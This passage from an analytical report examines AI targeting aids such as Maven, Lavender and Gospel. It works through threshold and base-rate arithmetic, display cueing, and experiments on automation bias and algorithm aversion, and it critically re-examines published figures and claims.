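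The two figures may also count different things. The 20 people were *in* a cell, whereas the Iraq cell *benefitted from* 2,000, a phrase that could include supporting staff elsewhere. If so, a fair comparison would also count Maven's supporting staff. Probasco confirmed that at least 21 companies helped build the system, and she saw their engineers working beside soldiers during the exercise. Other people operate the satellites, maintain the databases and test the algorithms. Contractors or staff elsewhere may now do some of the work that the 2,000 did.

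The comparison also doesn't show how well either cell chose its targets. "Performance" might mean targets handled per hour, or minutes from sighting to attack. Neither would measure how often the staff mistook a tanker for a launcher, how many civilians an attack would have killed, or whether the lawyer had time to read the file. The corps developed its methods in an exercise series called Scarlet Dragon, which starts with simulations and ends with live fire at practice targets, whereas the enemy in Iraq was real and had reasons to hide.

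Sensors, networks and weapons also improved in the twenty years between the two cells. To isolate Maven's contribution, the army would need to run the same exercise with the same sensors and number of people, once with Maven and once without. Probasco reports no such trial.

Later versions of the claim are firmer than the original. CSET's *MWI Podcast* (2024) page advertises the report with "two thousand fewer servicemembers", although Probasco wrote of staff members. The Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance writes "only 20 soldiers instead of 2,000". Pfaff, whom Probasco thanks for sharing his experience, writes more carefully that the work once needed "significantly more people".

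Sankar himself claimed an even larger reduction, telling CBS that planning 1,000 strikes in a day used to take 50 people two weeks and now takes one person four hours. At eight hours a day and five days a week, that cuts 4,000 hours of work to four. His comparison has the same weakness, because it omits what the 50 people checked as they worked.

A large saving is still plausible, because screening thousands of images is slow work for people and software can do much of it. The ratio of 100 to 1 is too poorly defined to support a stronger claim.

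### The checks that manual work supplied

The calls, briefings and hand-sorting that Pfaff treats mainly as delays do slow a staff without AI, but each also makes somebody compare information. In the orchard case, an analyst typing the intercept and the drone image into one report might notice that the radio was still transmitting from the same place after the vehicle had moved. An officer who rang another section to ask for its imagery might hear that farm tankers used the orchard every week. Whoever prepared the commander's briefing would have to explain the sequence aloud, and might realise that nobody had asked why a launcher would park under trees.

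These people found that mistake because their own tasks required them to see two conflicting pieces of information, though none of them had been assigned to look for it. As on a ship's bridge, people can catch an error only if they can see it, and an aid that combines the reports before anyone reads them can hide the discrepancy from even a well-trained staff.

Replacing several systems with one may also hide disagreements between data sources. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (Croxton, 2026) reports Stanley's statement that Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" systems for analysing data. Analysts switch between screens much less as a result. But an analyst with two systems open can see when they place the same vehicle in different fields. If a single system resolves the difference automatically and shows one position, the analyst has no reason to question it.

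Software can make many comparisons better than people can. It could test every new report against every feed for conflicts in time or position, without being affected by fatigue. But someone has to specify the comparisons first, and a designer who works from the written procedure will probably leave out checks that were never in it, as happened with the digital airspeed strip.

Manson describes an army artillery targeter who checked less as he came to trust the system. He began as a sceptic but found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept" as possible targets appeared, with little idea why the software had flagged them. One person's experience shows that this can happen, but not how common it is. Neither Pfaff nor Probasco counts the errors that manual collation used to catch, so the size of the loss is unknown.

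Palantir says it has added AI agents to check one step of the process that the company does not run. Whether this replaces a lost check depends on what information the agents have. If they read the same record as the staff, they may find a contradiction in it, but they cannot detect that the whole record describes the wrong building.

### New tasks, and the time to do them

An automated aid also creates work. In Pfaff's valley example, the soldiers had to tell the model what to search for, which required good ideas about what the vehicles might be doing. They thought of a feint and a hidden asset, and searched for signs of those. If the vehicles had spread out because two had broken down, the search might have returned plenty of radio traffic and supply trucks without anyone considering a repair. Setting parameters is therefore part of the analysis, even if it looks like operating a machine.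 Staffs would do well to record who set the parameters and which explanations the parameters left out.

Someone must also notice when an algorithm has stopped working well. Soldiers told Probasco's team that performance had dropped when the weather changed, and that they had worked with the developers to improve it. In other cases, operators switched algorithms off after noticing a loss of accuracy. It is encouraging that staff caught these errors, but they depended on people who could still judge the images for themselves and on a 90-day development cycle that regularly brought engineers and soldiers together. A unit that receives the finished software without that contact may be slower to notice problems. Terrill reports that the Marine Corps, which opened Maven to all its commands in October 2026, is encouraging each command to appoint someone to lead its introduction.

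Judging the machine's explanations is another new task, and it differs by role. Mitt Regan, a law professor at Georgetown, argues in the Lieber Institute's *Military AI as Sociotechnical Systems* (2025) that an engineer, a commander and a front-line operator each need a different kind of explanation. For the launcher, an engineer might want to know which training images resembled it. The analyst needs to know which part of the picture produced the label, and the commander needs to know what else the vehicle could be, so a single confidence score serves none of the three well. Regan also warns that adding a new technology to existing routines does not automatically improve performance, even if people reorganise their work around it.

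Pfaff expects the exchange to be worthwhile. He uses the economists John Kay and Mervyn King's distinction between puzzles, which have a right answer that more data can help to find, and mysteries, which may not have one. Identifying a type of vehicle is a puzzle, while the enemy commander's intentions and the effect that destroying the vehicle would have on the campaign are mysteries. If software handles more of the puzzles, the staff has more time for the mysteries, where Pfaff thinks human judgement matters most.

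That division is less clear in practice, because people often approach a mystery through the details of a puzzle. An analyst who has spent an hour working out what is under the netting may also have learned how this enemy hides things. Pfaff warns that as machines do more of the work, operators may no longer understand how the system reached its conclusions, and so lose the ability to notice when an output does not fit the situation. They can then become more confident even though they understand less.

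He proposes testing how well the whole arrangement of people and machines fits its surroundings, rather than trying to explain everything. Commanders have always used tools whose inner workings they did not understand, and they trusted those tools because somebody had calibrated them and colleagues were free to challenge the results. An AI system needs such testing more than a rangefinder does, because it affects what the staff notices.

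Pfaff does not measure how much time staffs gain, and they may not spend it on interpretation. Army leaders hope that Maven will help firing units make 1,000 good decisions an hour, according to Probasco, and a commander could use every saved minute to process another target. Pfaff also cites the philosopher John Zerilli and colleagues, who argue that people gradually lose the ability to do a task when they stop doing it, and that a system that rarely fails gives them little reason to stay alert. A unit could have its analysts work some cases by hand to keep in practice, though this would take up some of the time the software saved.

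## What the aid puts before the operator: thresholds, base rates and displays

A detection aid for launchers usually gives each object a score for how closely it resembles the launchers in its training data, and the analyst sees only the objects that score above a *threshold* somebody has chosen. Lowering the threshold makes more vehicles appear on the screen, although nothing has moved on the ground and the software recognises launchers no better than before.

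At any threshold, the aid makes two kinds of error. A *miss* is a real target it doesn't report, and a *false alarm* is something else it reports as a target. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but adds false alarms. Signal detection theory, developed in the 1950s partly to understand radar operators, describes this trade-off mathematically.

### A list of 585 objects

In an invented example, drones photograph 10,000 objects in a week, and 100 of them are military targets. The aid flags 90 per cent of the targets (its *sensitivity*) and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the other objects (its *false-alarm rate*).

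- Targets on the list: 0.90 × 100 = 90
- Other objects on the list: 0.05 × 9,900 = 495
- Length of the list: 90 + 495 = 585

*Precision* is the share of flagged objects that really are targets. Here it is 90 ÷ 585, or about 15 per cent. For every two targets flagged, the analyst will see eleven fuel tankers, buses and pieces of farm machinery.

The "90 per cent" is the chance that the aid will flag a vehicle if the vehicle is a target. Many people would read it as the chance that a flagged vehicle is a target, which is much lower. Only 100 of the 10,000 objects are targets, so the aid correctly flags 90 objects and wrongly flags 495, which is 5 per cent of the other 9,900. Overall accuracy hides this problem. The aid classifies 9,495 objects correctly, so its maker could truthfully advertise 95 per cent accuracy, even though software that never flagged anything would reach 99 per cent.

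The ten missed targets are among the 9,415 objects the aid did not flag, which the analyst has no reason to open. An analyst who checks every flag will therefore learn a lot about the aid's false alarms but almost nothing about its misses.

### Moving the threshold

To work out what a different threshold would do, one needs an assumption about the scores. The usual one is that the targets' scores form a bell curve, and the other objects' scores form a second bell curve of the same width, centred lower. The curves overlap, since a tanker under netting may score higher than a half-hidden launcher. The distance between their centres, in standard deviations, measures how well the aid tells the two groups apart:

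d′ = z(sensitivity) − z(false-alarm rate) = 1.28 − (−1.64) ≈ 2.9

Here z converts a proportion into a position on a standard bell curve. Better cameras or better training data can increase d′. Moving the threshold leaves it unchanged and only alters where the line falls across the two curves. For the same aid and the same 10,000 objects, the possible lists look like this:

| Threshold | Targets flagged | False alarms | Length of list | Precision |
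|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | 95 | 990 | 1,085 | 9% |
| As in the example | 90 | 495 | 585 | 15% |
| Higher | 73 | 99 | 172 | 42% |
| Much higher | 43 | 10 | 53 | 81% |

The last list is a pleasure to work with, but it leaves out 57 of the 100 targets.

Which row is best depends on what happens after a flag. If a flag only sends a drone for another look, a false alarm wastes a few minutes, and the division may prefer the long list to losing a bridge. If a flag leads almost directly to an attack, a false alarm may kill a family. Someone who considers a false alarm nine times as bad as a miss should want to see only objects that are at least 90 per cent likely to be targets, since 9 ÷ (9 + 1) = 0.9.

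An engineer can do that sum, but the "nine" is a judgement about lives and military risk that the commander should make. The rule also works only if scores behave like probabilities. A score of 90 out of 100 may mean only that an object ranks above most others. To find out how many objects with that score are targets, someone would have to check a sample of them.

### The same aid where targets are rare

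Precision also depends on the *base rate*, the share of real targets among everything the aid examines. In the original example, the aid is 18 times as likely to flag a target as a non-target (0.90 ÷ 0.05). A flag therefore multiplies the odds that an object is a target by 18, from 1:99 to 18:99, which gives the same 15 per cent probability.

If 1,000 of the 10,000 objects were targets, the aid would flag 900 of them and 450 other objects, and precision would be 67 per cent. With the same software and threshold but only 20 targets, it would flag 18 of them and about 499 other objects, and precision would fall below 4 per cent.

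Testing can overstate how precise the aid will be in use. If half the vehicles in a developer's test pictures are launchers, the developer will measure a precision of about 95 per cent. An army that flies the aid over farmland, where launchers are much rarer, will get the list of 585.

The base rate also matters during a war, because it falls as a force destroys its targets. Once most of the launchers in an area are gone, a larger share of what the aid flags there will be wrong. If the commander responds to having fewer targets by lowering the threshold, precision falls further.

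### What the published figures for Maven measure

The earliest public accuracy figure for Project Maven comes from its first deployment, in the Middle East in December 2017. The software searched for objects in video from ScanEagle, a small reconnaissance drone. A week into combat trials, it was identifying people, vehicles and types of building with about 80 per cent accuracy, according to Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*, which took the figure from the news site Defense One.

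Jack Shanahan, the general who ran the project, said at the time that a real location always differed from the training videos, perhaps with more scrub, fewer buildings or unfamiliar animals, so the team needed the first five days to refine the algorithm, IBTimes UK reported. The 80 per cent figure therefore probably describes software that engineers had just adjusted to one place and one camera. It would be a poor guide to how the same software performed when it was first used somewhere new.

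Press coverage of the later Maven Smart System often gives a lower figure, about 60 per cent, which comes from Bloomberg's reporting on the 18th Airborne Corps. On its own, the figure could mean that Maven found 60 of every 100 tanks (sensitivity) or that 60 of every 100 objects it labelled as tanks were tanks (precision). The example above shows how much the two can differ.

The two figures also don't show that Maven got worse, because they come from different software doing different tasks. Neither should be used as an estimate of Maven's accuracy in the 2026 war with Iran. Probasco reported that even a change in the weather can lower performance, so a commander would need to know where, in what season and with what sensor any single percentage was measured before relying on it.

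### Where a highlight sends the eye

Designers choose which objects to report and also how to show them. A box around a vehicle in a video saves the analyst from searching the whole picture, but the analyst then spends less time looking at the rest of it.

Psychologists have studied this with *cues*, marks that direct a person to a likely target. *Target cuing in visual search* (Yeh, Wickens and Seagull, 1999) reports two experiments with see-through helmet-mounted displays, which lay symbols over the wearer's view. Participants searched for targets hidden in terrain while monitoring information on the display. The first experiment varied how closely the cue corresponded to a place in the outside world, and the second compared the helmet display with a hand-held one.

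In both experiments, cues helped people detect expected targets but drew their attention away from unexpected ones. The hand-held display drew less attention away, even though users had to look down at it. A mark in the middle of a person's view seems harder to look past than one on a separate screen.

Unexpected targets are a fair stand-in for much of what a targeting staff needs to notice, such as a family leaving a farmhouse, which classifiers aren't built to mark. If the cue has the same effect at a desk as it had in the helmet display, an analyst who looks straight at a boxed launcher is more likely to miss the family than one who had to search the orchard for the launcher.

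A cue can also mark the wrong object. In *Fast, Accurate, but Sometimes Too-Compelling Support*, Warden, Wickens and colleagues (2023) had 56 participants search a room of 48 objects for one they had just seen. Some searched unaided, and others wore an augmented-reality headset that gave them a cue, such as an arrow pointing at the object. Cues that gave the location made the search more effective. The arrow helped most when it was right, but it was also the cue that participants were most inclined to follow without checking when it was wrong.

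Designers therefore need to consider the false alarm rate before choosing the most noticeable highlight, which helps if nearly everything it marks is a target but does harm if six marks in seven are false alarms. Both experiments tested people searching a scene through a headset. The effects may be smaller in a headquarters, where an imagery analyst can zoom in, replay the video or ask a colleague. But they may be larger late in a shift, when the analyst has already looked at several hundred boxes.

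### Lavender and the threshold as a command decision

The same arithmetic applies when the objects are people. The best-known case is Lavender, a program that Israeli intelligence used in Gaza after the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023. Most public knowledge of it began with +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation that drew on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers.

According to these officers, Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for the likelihood of being a militant. Officers set and changed the score above which a person became a potential target for assassination. One senior officer, B., said that his superiors constantly demanded more targets, and that on days when too few people scored high enough "we attacked at a lower threshold". At its peak the system marked 37,000 people. B. said that when officers defined a Hamas operative more broadly,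 the system began to mark police officers and civil defence workers.

Human Rights Watch (2024) inferred how the scoring probably works from a lecture and a book by two officers of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence division. The likely method is *positive-unlabelled learning*. Engineers give the program records of people they believe to be militants and a large set of records of people whose status they do not know, and it identifies people in the second group who resemble those in the first. Belonging to a chat group with a suspected militant or repeatedly changing phones or addresses can raise a person's score.

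This method has two weaknesses that bear on precision. First, nobody can measure the false-alarm rate directly without a group of people known to be civilians. Second, war changes what the features mean. Once hundreds of thousands of people have fled their homes, a new address is weak evidence. Maven's first algorithm had a similar problem when it was used on scenes with scrub and animals that were missing from its training videos.

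The officers said that Lavender was wrong in about 10 per cent of cases. That figure came from a manual check of several hundred people the system had selected, which found that 90 per cent had an affiliation with Hamas. The army then approved the general use of Lavender's lists about two weeks into the war. In the terms used above, 90 per cent is a precision. If it held for all 37,000 people, 3,700 of them had no such affiliation. In a population of about 2.3 million, even that many errors would be a false-alarm rate of less than 0.2 per cent.

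There is good reason to think the real precision was sometimes lower. The check applied to the threshold in force at the time, and B. described officers lowering that threshold afterwards. The check also tested for affiliation with Hamas, a looser standard than membership of its armed wing. A source who had worked with the team that trained Lavender told the magazine that the training data included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, whom he did not consider militants. If the definition used to identify targets was wrong, checking results against it would not reveal the error.

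The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) reject this account. They told the Guardian that Lavender is "not a system, but simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, and that the military does not use artificial intelligence to predict whether someone is a terrorist. In a longer explanation, the IDF (2024) add that Lavender is not a list of people eligible for attack and that an entry in it can never be the sole basis for a target. They say a trained analyst must always identify the target and another officer must approve it.

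Part of this denial is hard to reconcile with what an Israeli officer said before the war. In February 2023 the head of AI at Unit 8200 lectured on a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists", which rated people by their suspected links to militant groups. Human Rights Watch believes that the tool was either Lavender or something built on the same technology. The rest of the denial describes what the IDF's rules require. That description and the officers' accounts of what they did could both be accurate if units did not follow the rules.

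How long people spent on each name is also in dispute. B. told +972 Magazine that he took about 20 seconds, long enough to check that the target was a man. The Washington Post reported eight months later that vetting a recommendation from Lavender or Gospel, a companion system for physical targets, took from three minutes to five hours. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin cite the Post's investigation in *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) and conclude that the early reports of decisions within seconds were likely incorrect. They think the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels that commanders were willing to accept.

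They are probably right that 20 seconds was not the norm everywhere, since the number comes from one officer describing his own work. But the Washington Post's findings are less reassuring than their summary suggests. Before the war, analysts needed two pieces of human intelligence to confirm a prediction from Lavender. Two people told the newspaper that the requirement fell to one when the war began. A soldier said that some poorly trained troops attacked people with no confirmation, and another source said that at times the only check was whether the target was male. The two investigations agree on that last point. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, points out that outsiders cannot fully test such claims unless the IDF opens its systems to them.

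In The National's *Israel's AI targeting of Gaza criticised for potential analytical errors* (2024), David Omand, a former head of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, drew a conclusion similar to that of Kahn and colleagues. He said that if things were going wrong, it was because people had "the wrong rules, not because the machines are malfunctioning". A threshold is such a rule, and a program that flags more civilians after an officer lowers the threshold is working as designed.

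But the rules can't be separated so neatly from the machine. A commander who sets the threshold at 80 needs to know what a score of 80 means, and that depends on whom the engineers counted as militants months earlier. The same order, given with two versions of the software, could endanger very different numbers of civilians. People made all of these choices and are still responsible for them, but the officer with authority over the threshold may not understand the decision as well as the engineers who prepared it.

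### Gospel, and what reached the commander

Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, recommends structures and other physical targets. The Washington Post describes it as a collection of hundreds of predictive algorithms, which search intercepted messages, satellite images and social networks for targets such as tunnels and buried rockets. One algorithm looked for a type of fabric that Hamas used to hide its digging. A former officer said that the tools cut a week of work to 30 minutes. After an analyst vets a recommendation, a senior officer adds it to the "target bank", the military's store of prepared targets.

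The IDF says that Gospel suggests objects for an analyst to research, but media sources discussed in RUSI's *Israel's Targeting AI* claim that the analyst merely confirms its output. Gospel clearly increased the number of targets. Aviv Kohavi, a former chief of staff, said that analysts had once added 50 targets in Gaza a year, and that the machine produced 100 a day. He gave no precision for either method, so the comparison cannot show how many more real targets Israel found. The IDF began using Gospel heavily when its target bank ran low, and searching the same ground at that point would probably return more false alarms.

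An analyst who double-clicked on a prediction could see the information behind it, but reports for senior commanders did not say whether a finding came from an algorithm or from human sources. A former senior official doubted that the people writing the reports always knew. A commander might reasonably trust an informant's report and a prediction with 60 per cent precision to different degrees, but could not do so if the two looked identical on the page.

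Another display reduced an estimate of civilian presence to a colour. A soldier told the Washington Post about a program his unit used for a bombing campaign against some 50 buildings in northern Gaza. Analysts estimated how many people were in a district by counting the phones connected to a nearby cell tower, then divided by the number who normally lived there. If the result was 25 per cent or less, the building showed green and could go to a commander for a decision. The method did not count people whose phones were off or out of power, or children without phones.

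If 1,000 people normally live in a district and 240 phones connect to the tower, the program reports 24 per cent and shows green. But if each phone belongs to an adult accompanied by one child, 480 people are there and the light should be red or yellow. The number of residents may be wrong too. Human Rights Watch found data that the Israeli military had apparently published online by mistake. The data included population figures for 620 blocks of Gaza that matched a census about ten years old, although Human Rights Watch could not confirm how the military used them. Even if 24 per cent were correct, a building that normally houses 50 people would have about 12 inside, and the light would still be green.

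## How people respond to machine recommendations: the experiments

A box that software draws around a vehicle does no harm until someone acts on it. Psychologists call it *automation bias* when operators rely on an automated aid more than its accuracy warrants, and *algorithm aversion* when they reject output they should have used.

Automation bias produces two kinds of error. In an error of *commission*, the operator acts on a wrong output. For example, a classifier labels a fuel tanker a launcher, and the analyst reports it as one. In an error of *omission*, the operator fails to act because the aid reported nothing. For example, a launcher is plainly visible in the drone's video, but the analyst doesn't notice it because the classifier didn't mark it.

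An operator can accept a wrong recommendation without being biased. Suppose an analyst identifies 70 per cent of vehicles correctly and the aid identifies 90 per cent. If the analyst can't tell which of the aid's labels are wrong, the best policy is to accept them all, even though one in ten will be a mistake. Accepting a wrong label becomes bias when the analyst could have known better, for instance from a second report that nobody opened. An experiment on automation bias therefore has to give people a way to find out when the aid is wrong.

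Researchers use the term "algorithm aversion" loosely. *Demographic influences on trust in artificial intelligence across cognitive domains* describes it as preferring human judgement after seeing an algorithm make mistakes, even if the algorithm does better than people on average. Kahn and colleagues apply the term to any case where people reject an algorithm's advice in favour of their own judgement. Their example is the crew of the cruiser USS Vincennes, who disregarded correct information from their combat system before shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988.

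### Why a better aid's mistakes are harder to catch

Experiments support John Zerilli's point that people become less alert when a system rarely fails. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, who found that people made more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied between high and low.

In a hypothetical example, a staff analyst checks 1,000 labels from each of three aids and becomes less watchful as the aids get better.

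| Accuracy of the aid | Wrong labels | Share the analyst catches | Wrong labels that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 200 | 90% | 20 |
| 95% | 50 | 50% | 25 |
| 99% | 10 | 20% | 8 |

The 95 per cent aid makes a quarter as many mistakes as the 80 per cent aid, but a larger number get past the analyst. With the 99 per cent aid that number falls again, although the analyst now misses eight in ten of the aid's mistakes. Whether a more accurate aid makes the whole arrangement safer therefore depends on how quickly the analyst's checking deteriorates as accuracy rises, which nobody can work out from the aid's accuracy alone.

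The worst aid gets one label in five wrong, so the analyst soon learns what its mistakes look like and finds that checking is worthwhile. With the best aid, the analyst would have to check about a hundred labels to find one mistake. At a minute per label, that would take more than an hour and a half, and a busy analyst has good reason to use the time for something else.

Kahn and colleagues conclude that automation bias is mainly a problem of human factors and training. Training can teach people what an aid's mistakes look like, but it doesn't change how rarely they occur, so part of the problem lies in the task. The comparison in the 2016 review also doesn't separate the aid's accuracy from its consistency. People whose aid was inconsistent had seen it fail, which may have kept them alert.

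### Friendly or enemy

The largest experiment on military advice tested members of the public. For *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023; published in a journal in 2024), Horowitz and Kahn surveyed 9,000 adults in 2022, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Japan.

Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary's. They learned to tell the two apart by the taper of the wing and the shapes of the wingtip and tail. After five practice rounds with immediate feedback, they did ten more rounds with part of the aircraft hidden and a time limit of ten or seven seconds.

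In most rounds, a "team member" then offered its own identification, and participants could keep their answer or change it. Participants read that this adviser was either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and that it either had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still being tested and trained. In about one round in nine, participants received no advice and their first answer stood. Participants did not know that the researchers had made the advice right or wrong at random.

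People changed their answer in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. How often they did so after advice from an AI depended on how much they knew about AI, which Horowitz and Kahn measured with an index of knowledge, familiarity and experience. The estimated rate was 20 per cent for people with the least background, 25 per cent for people with some, and 16 per cent for people with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, the tendency of people who know a little about a subject to overrate their understanding of it. On this view, beginners distrust AI, people who know a little trust it too much, and well-informed people come closest to trusting it the right amount.

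The curve is only suggestive evidence about automation bias, because the study's main measure also counts people who used the aid well by switching from a wrong answer to a right one. The fall to 16 per cent could mean that well-informed people were less likely to accept bad advice, or that they were less willing to change their answers even when the advice was good.

One result supports the more favourable interpretation. Among people who had done badly during practice, Horowitz and Kahn found that the share of answer changes that corrected a mistake, rather than introducing one, rose from about half to nearly 70 per cent as AI background increased. However, few people were at the top of the AI background scale. Only 25 of the 9,016 respondents got both questions in the AI quiz completely right.

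The task was also hard. Participants averaged 2.65 correct answers out of five during practice, barely better than chance. Those who got none right in practice later changed their answer after AI advice more than 25 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent for those with a perfect score. A person who is guessing has little reason to ignore an adviser presented as trained for the task.

In the survey, people with above-average trust in AI were much more likely to follow an algorithm if they had read that it was well tested, but the description made little difference to people who trusted AI less. If the same holds in an army, a certificate of testing will do little to persuade operators who have less trust in AI.

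### Cadets and civilians

Horowitz and Kahn thought the public was a reasonable stand-in for military personnel because they saw no reason why soldiers would handle such a task differently. In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues tested that assumption by giving the same exercise to cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. The director of a compulsory international relations course emailed 529 cadets, and 236 completed the survey. The researchers compared them with the 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

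The researchers saw reasons to expect either result. Officers under pressure to act quickly might rely on a machine, especially if they knew little about how it worked. But cadets learn about military technology and its responsible use, whatever subject they study, and expect to depend on such systems in combat.

The cadets were more likely than the civilians to call AI exciting and to see many benefits in it, but also more likely to call it dangerous. Civilians who thought AI more accurate than humans outnumbered those who disagreed by 27 percentage points, while among cadets those who disagreed were ahead by 7 points.

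| Measure | Cadets | Matched public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Changed answer, according to the descriptive tables | 14% | 23% |
| Changed answer, according to the text | 6.5% | 11.6% |
| Changed answer after advice from a well-tested source | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| Changed answer after advice from a source still in testing | 4.6% | 11.4% |
| Switched to wrong AI advice, as a share of easy rounds with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
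| "Algorithm aversion", as a share of the same rounds | 44.4% | 45.1% |

Cadets changed their answers less often than civilians did. They switched nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in testing, while the civilians hardly distinguished between the two. Neither group cared much whether the adviser was human or artificial. The cadets switched 6.1 and 6.5 per cent of the time for the two kinds of adviser, and the civilians 11.1 and 12.1 per cent.

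Kahn and colleagues call the cadets' behaviour well calibrated, meaning that they adjusted their trust to the quality of the source. This was a sensible response to what they had been told, but the advice was equally likely to be wrong under either description, so the label gave no information about its accuracy. An officer who reads that a classifier has passed extensive tests is in a similar position if the test pictures were half launchers and half tankers but the division is flying over farmland.

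### What the percentages count

The paper gives two sets of figures for how often people changed their answers, one about twice the other, and does not explain the difference. The higher figures, 14 and 23 per cent, are easy to interpret because they are averages over the rounds in which people received advice, 2,072 for the cadets and 6,254 for the public. They also match the scale of the earlier study's result, 23 per cent among all 9,000 adults.

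The lower figures, 6.5 and 11.6 per cent, may come from counting only the changes that followed AI advice but dividing by all rounds with advice, human or AI, which would give about half the true rate. The public's figures fit this explanation, because 12.1 per cent for AI and 11.1 per cent for humans add up to the 23 per cent in the table. The cadets' figures add up to 12.6 per cent, slightly less than the 14 in their table, so the explanation is plausible but not certain. On either set, cadets changed their answers roughly three-fifths as often as civilians. The absolute rates are less certain, but the higher set is the better one to quote.

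The figures for wrong advice should also be read carefully. Kahn and colleagues measured automation bias only in the easier rounds, where participants could check the aircraft against a guide. They counted how often participants switched from their first answer to an AI's wrong one. This happened 20 times among the cadets and 143 times among the civilians.

The paper divides these counts by 516 and 1,592 rounds. Those totals roughly match the expected number of easy rounds with AI advice, whether right or wrong (702 people × 5 easy rounds × 45 per cent ≈ 1,580). The advice was wrong in only about half of those rounds, so the real rates of following wrong advice must be about twice the published 3.9 and 9.0 per cent. A separate statistical model in the same paper, restricted to rounds with wrong advice, confirms this. It estimates the rates at 8.3 per cent for cadets (95 per cent confidence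 interval 4.4 to 12.1) and 18.2 per cent for the public (15.0 to 21.3). The difference between the groups remains clear, since the intervals do not overlap.

The figures for aversion are harder to take literally. About 800 of the public's rounds would have had correct advice, and the paper counts 718 cases of aversion, which would mean that people rejected correct advice about nine times out of ten. More likely, the count includes everyone who kept their first answer when the advice was correct, even if that answer was already correct. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't separate distrust of the aid from confidence in one's own answer.

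If the count includes people who already agreed, it does not support the paper's finding that aversion was far more common than automation bias. The similar totals, 44.4 and 45.1 per cent, also do not show that cadets and civilians were equally averse. The groups differed greatly in how often they got the practice rounds right, so they probably also differed in how often they had anything to correct.

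### Why the cadets did better

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and exposure to AI made the cadets harder to mislead, though they say they cannot prove it. Their model supports this only in part. Being at West Point cut the odds of following wrong advice by about 60 per cent, after allowing for age, sex, trust in AI, AI background and practice scores. But neither AI background nor practice scores predicted whether people followed wrong advice, so the cadets' resistance does not seem to have come from what they knew about AI, at least as the survey measured it.

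Another possible explanation is the timing of the surveys. The civilians answered in 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, and the cadets in 2025, when many people had seen a chatbot state something false with complete confidence. Kahn and colleagues reply that the aircraft task needs no technical knowledge and that the average person's understanding of AI has probably changed little. But people may have become more willing to doubt a machine, even though the task stayed the same. A new survey of civilians would settle this fairly cheaply. It could also recruit only Americans, since the civilians in the first survey came from nine countries.

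The stakes were low for everyone. Cadets earned bonus points worth 0.1 per cent of their course total for completing the survey, regardless of accuracy, and half of them finished within 12 minutes. Conscientious people might try hard anyway, and cadets who volunteer at their course director's request may be more conscientious than most. That would be enough to make them look at the wing tip a second time, but it would be weak evidence of how they would behave with a bridge to protect and a commander waiting.

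### A robot that disagreed at random

Participants deferred to the machine far more often in a study that tried to make the decision feel serious. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports two simulations of drone warfare, the first with 135 people. The researchers reminded participants that mistakes could kill children, but did not try to reproduce the military's methods of identifying targets.

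In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight aerial images for about two-thirds of a second each, every one with a symbol marking the place as enemy or civilian. They then saw one of the images again without its symbol and had to recall which symbol it had carried. A humanlike robot gave its opinion, and participants then answered again and chose whether to fire a missile. The robot had told them that it could make mistakes and that the decision was theirs. It agreed or disagreed with them at random, and they did not learn during the exercise whether any answer was right.

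People almost always kept their answer when the robot agreed, but when it disagreed they reversed their identification 58 per cent of the time and their decision whether to fire 62 per cent of the time. Their first answers had been right in 72 per cent of rounds. In the rounds where the robot disagreed, accuracy fell to 54 per cent, not much better than chance.

The published percentages imply that participants abandoned about 53 per cent of their right answers and about 72 per cent of their wrong ones, so they retained some sense of which memories to trust. Those who kept their answers had initially been more confident (66 out of 100) than those who switched (49). Those who switched were no more confident afterwards, so they seem to have adopted the robot's answer without being convinced by it.

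Participants were less willing to change an answer from "civilian" to "enemy" than from "enemy" to "civilian". Holbrook and colleagues interpret this as a sign that participants took the task seriously and were reluctant to kill, even in a simulation. It made no difference whether the robot stood in the room or appeared on a screen. The second experiment compared robots of different designs. Participants trusted the most humanlike robot slightly more than the least humanlike one, and most again changed their answers when the robot disagreed.

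Whether this was overtrust depends on what participants could have known. If someone is right 72 per cent of the time and believes the robot is equally good, each is equally likely to be right when they disagree, so switching is as reasonable as staying. The participants rated the robot as quite intelligent and saw no results that could correct that impression. They were wrong about the robot, but they did not clearly reason badly. Operators can make the same mistake if an army gives them an aid without telling them how often it is wrong where they are using it.

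The 58 per cent here and the 8 per cent for the cadets measure different things under different conditions, so the gap does not mean that grave decisions make people more compliant. Holbrook's figure counts only disagreements, whereas the 8 per cent covers every easy round in which the AI was wrong, including rounds where the cadet had already made the same mistake. More importantly, cadets could check the aircraft against a guide. Holbrook's participants had only a fading memory of the symbol, which no amount of care could restore, and the right to refuse an output is of little use to people who have nothing to check it against.

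### Experiments with military personnel

The most realistic experiment so far suggests the opposite. *Black Box Warfare* (*Journal of Conflict Resolution*, July 2026) tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel on a close replica of a decision-support system that a military uses for targeting. Its abstract, reprinted in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports strong evidence of algorithm aversion in two experiments, especially where an attack would cause heavy collateral damage. Features that explained the recommendations reduced this aversion and led to "more thoughtful evaluations" of them.

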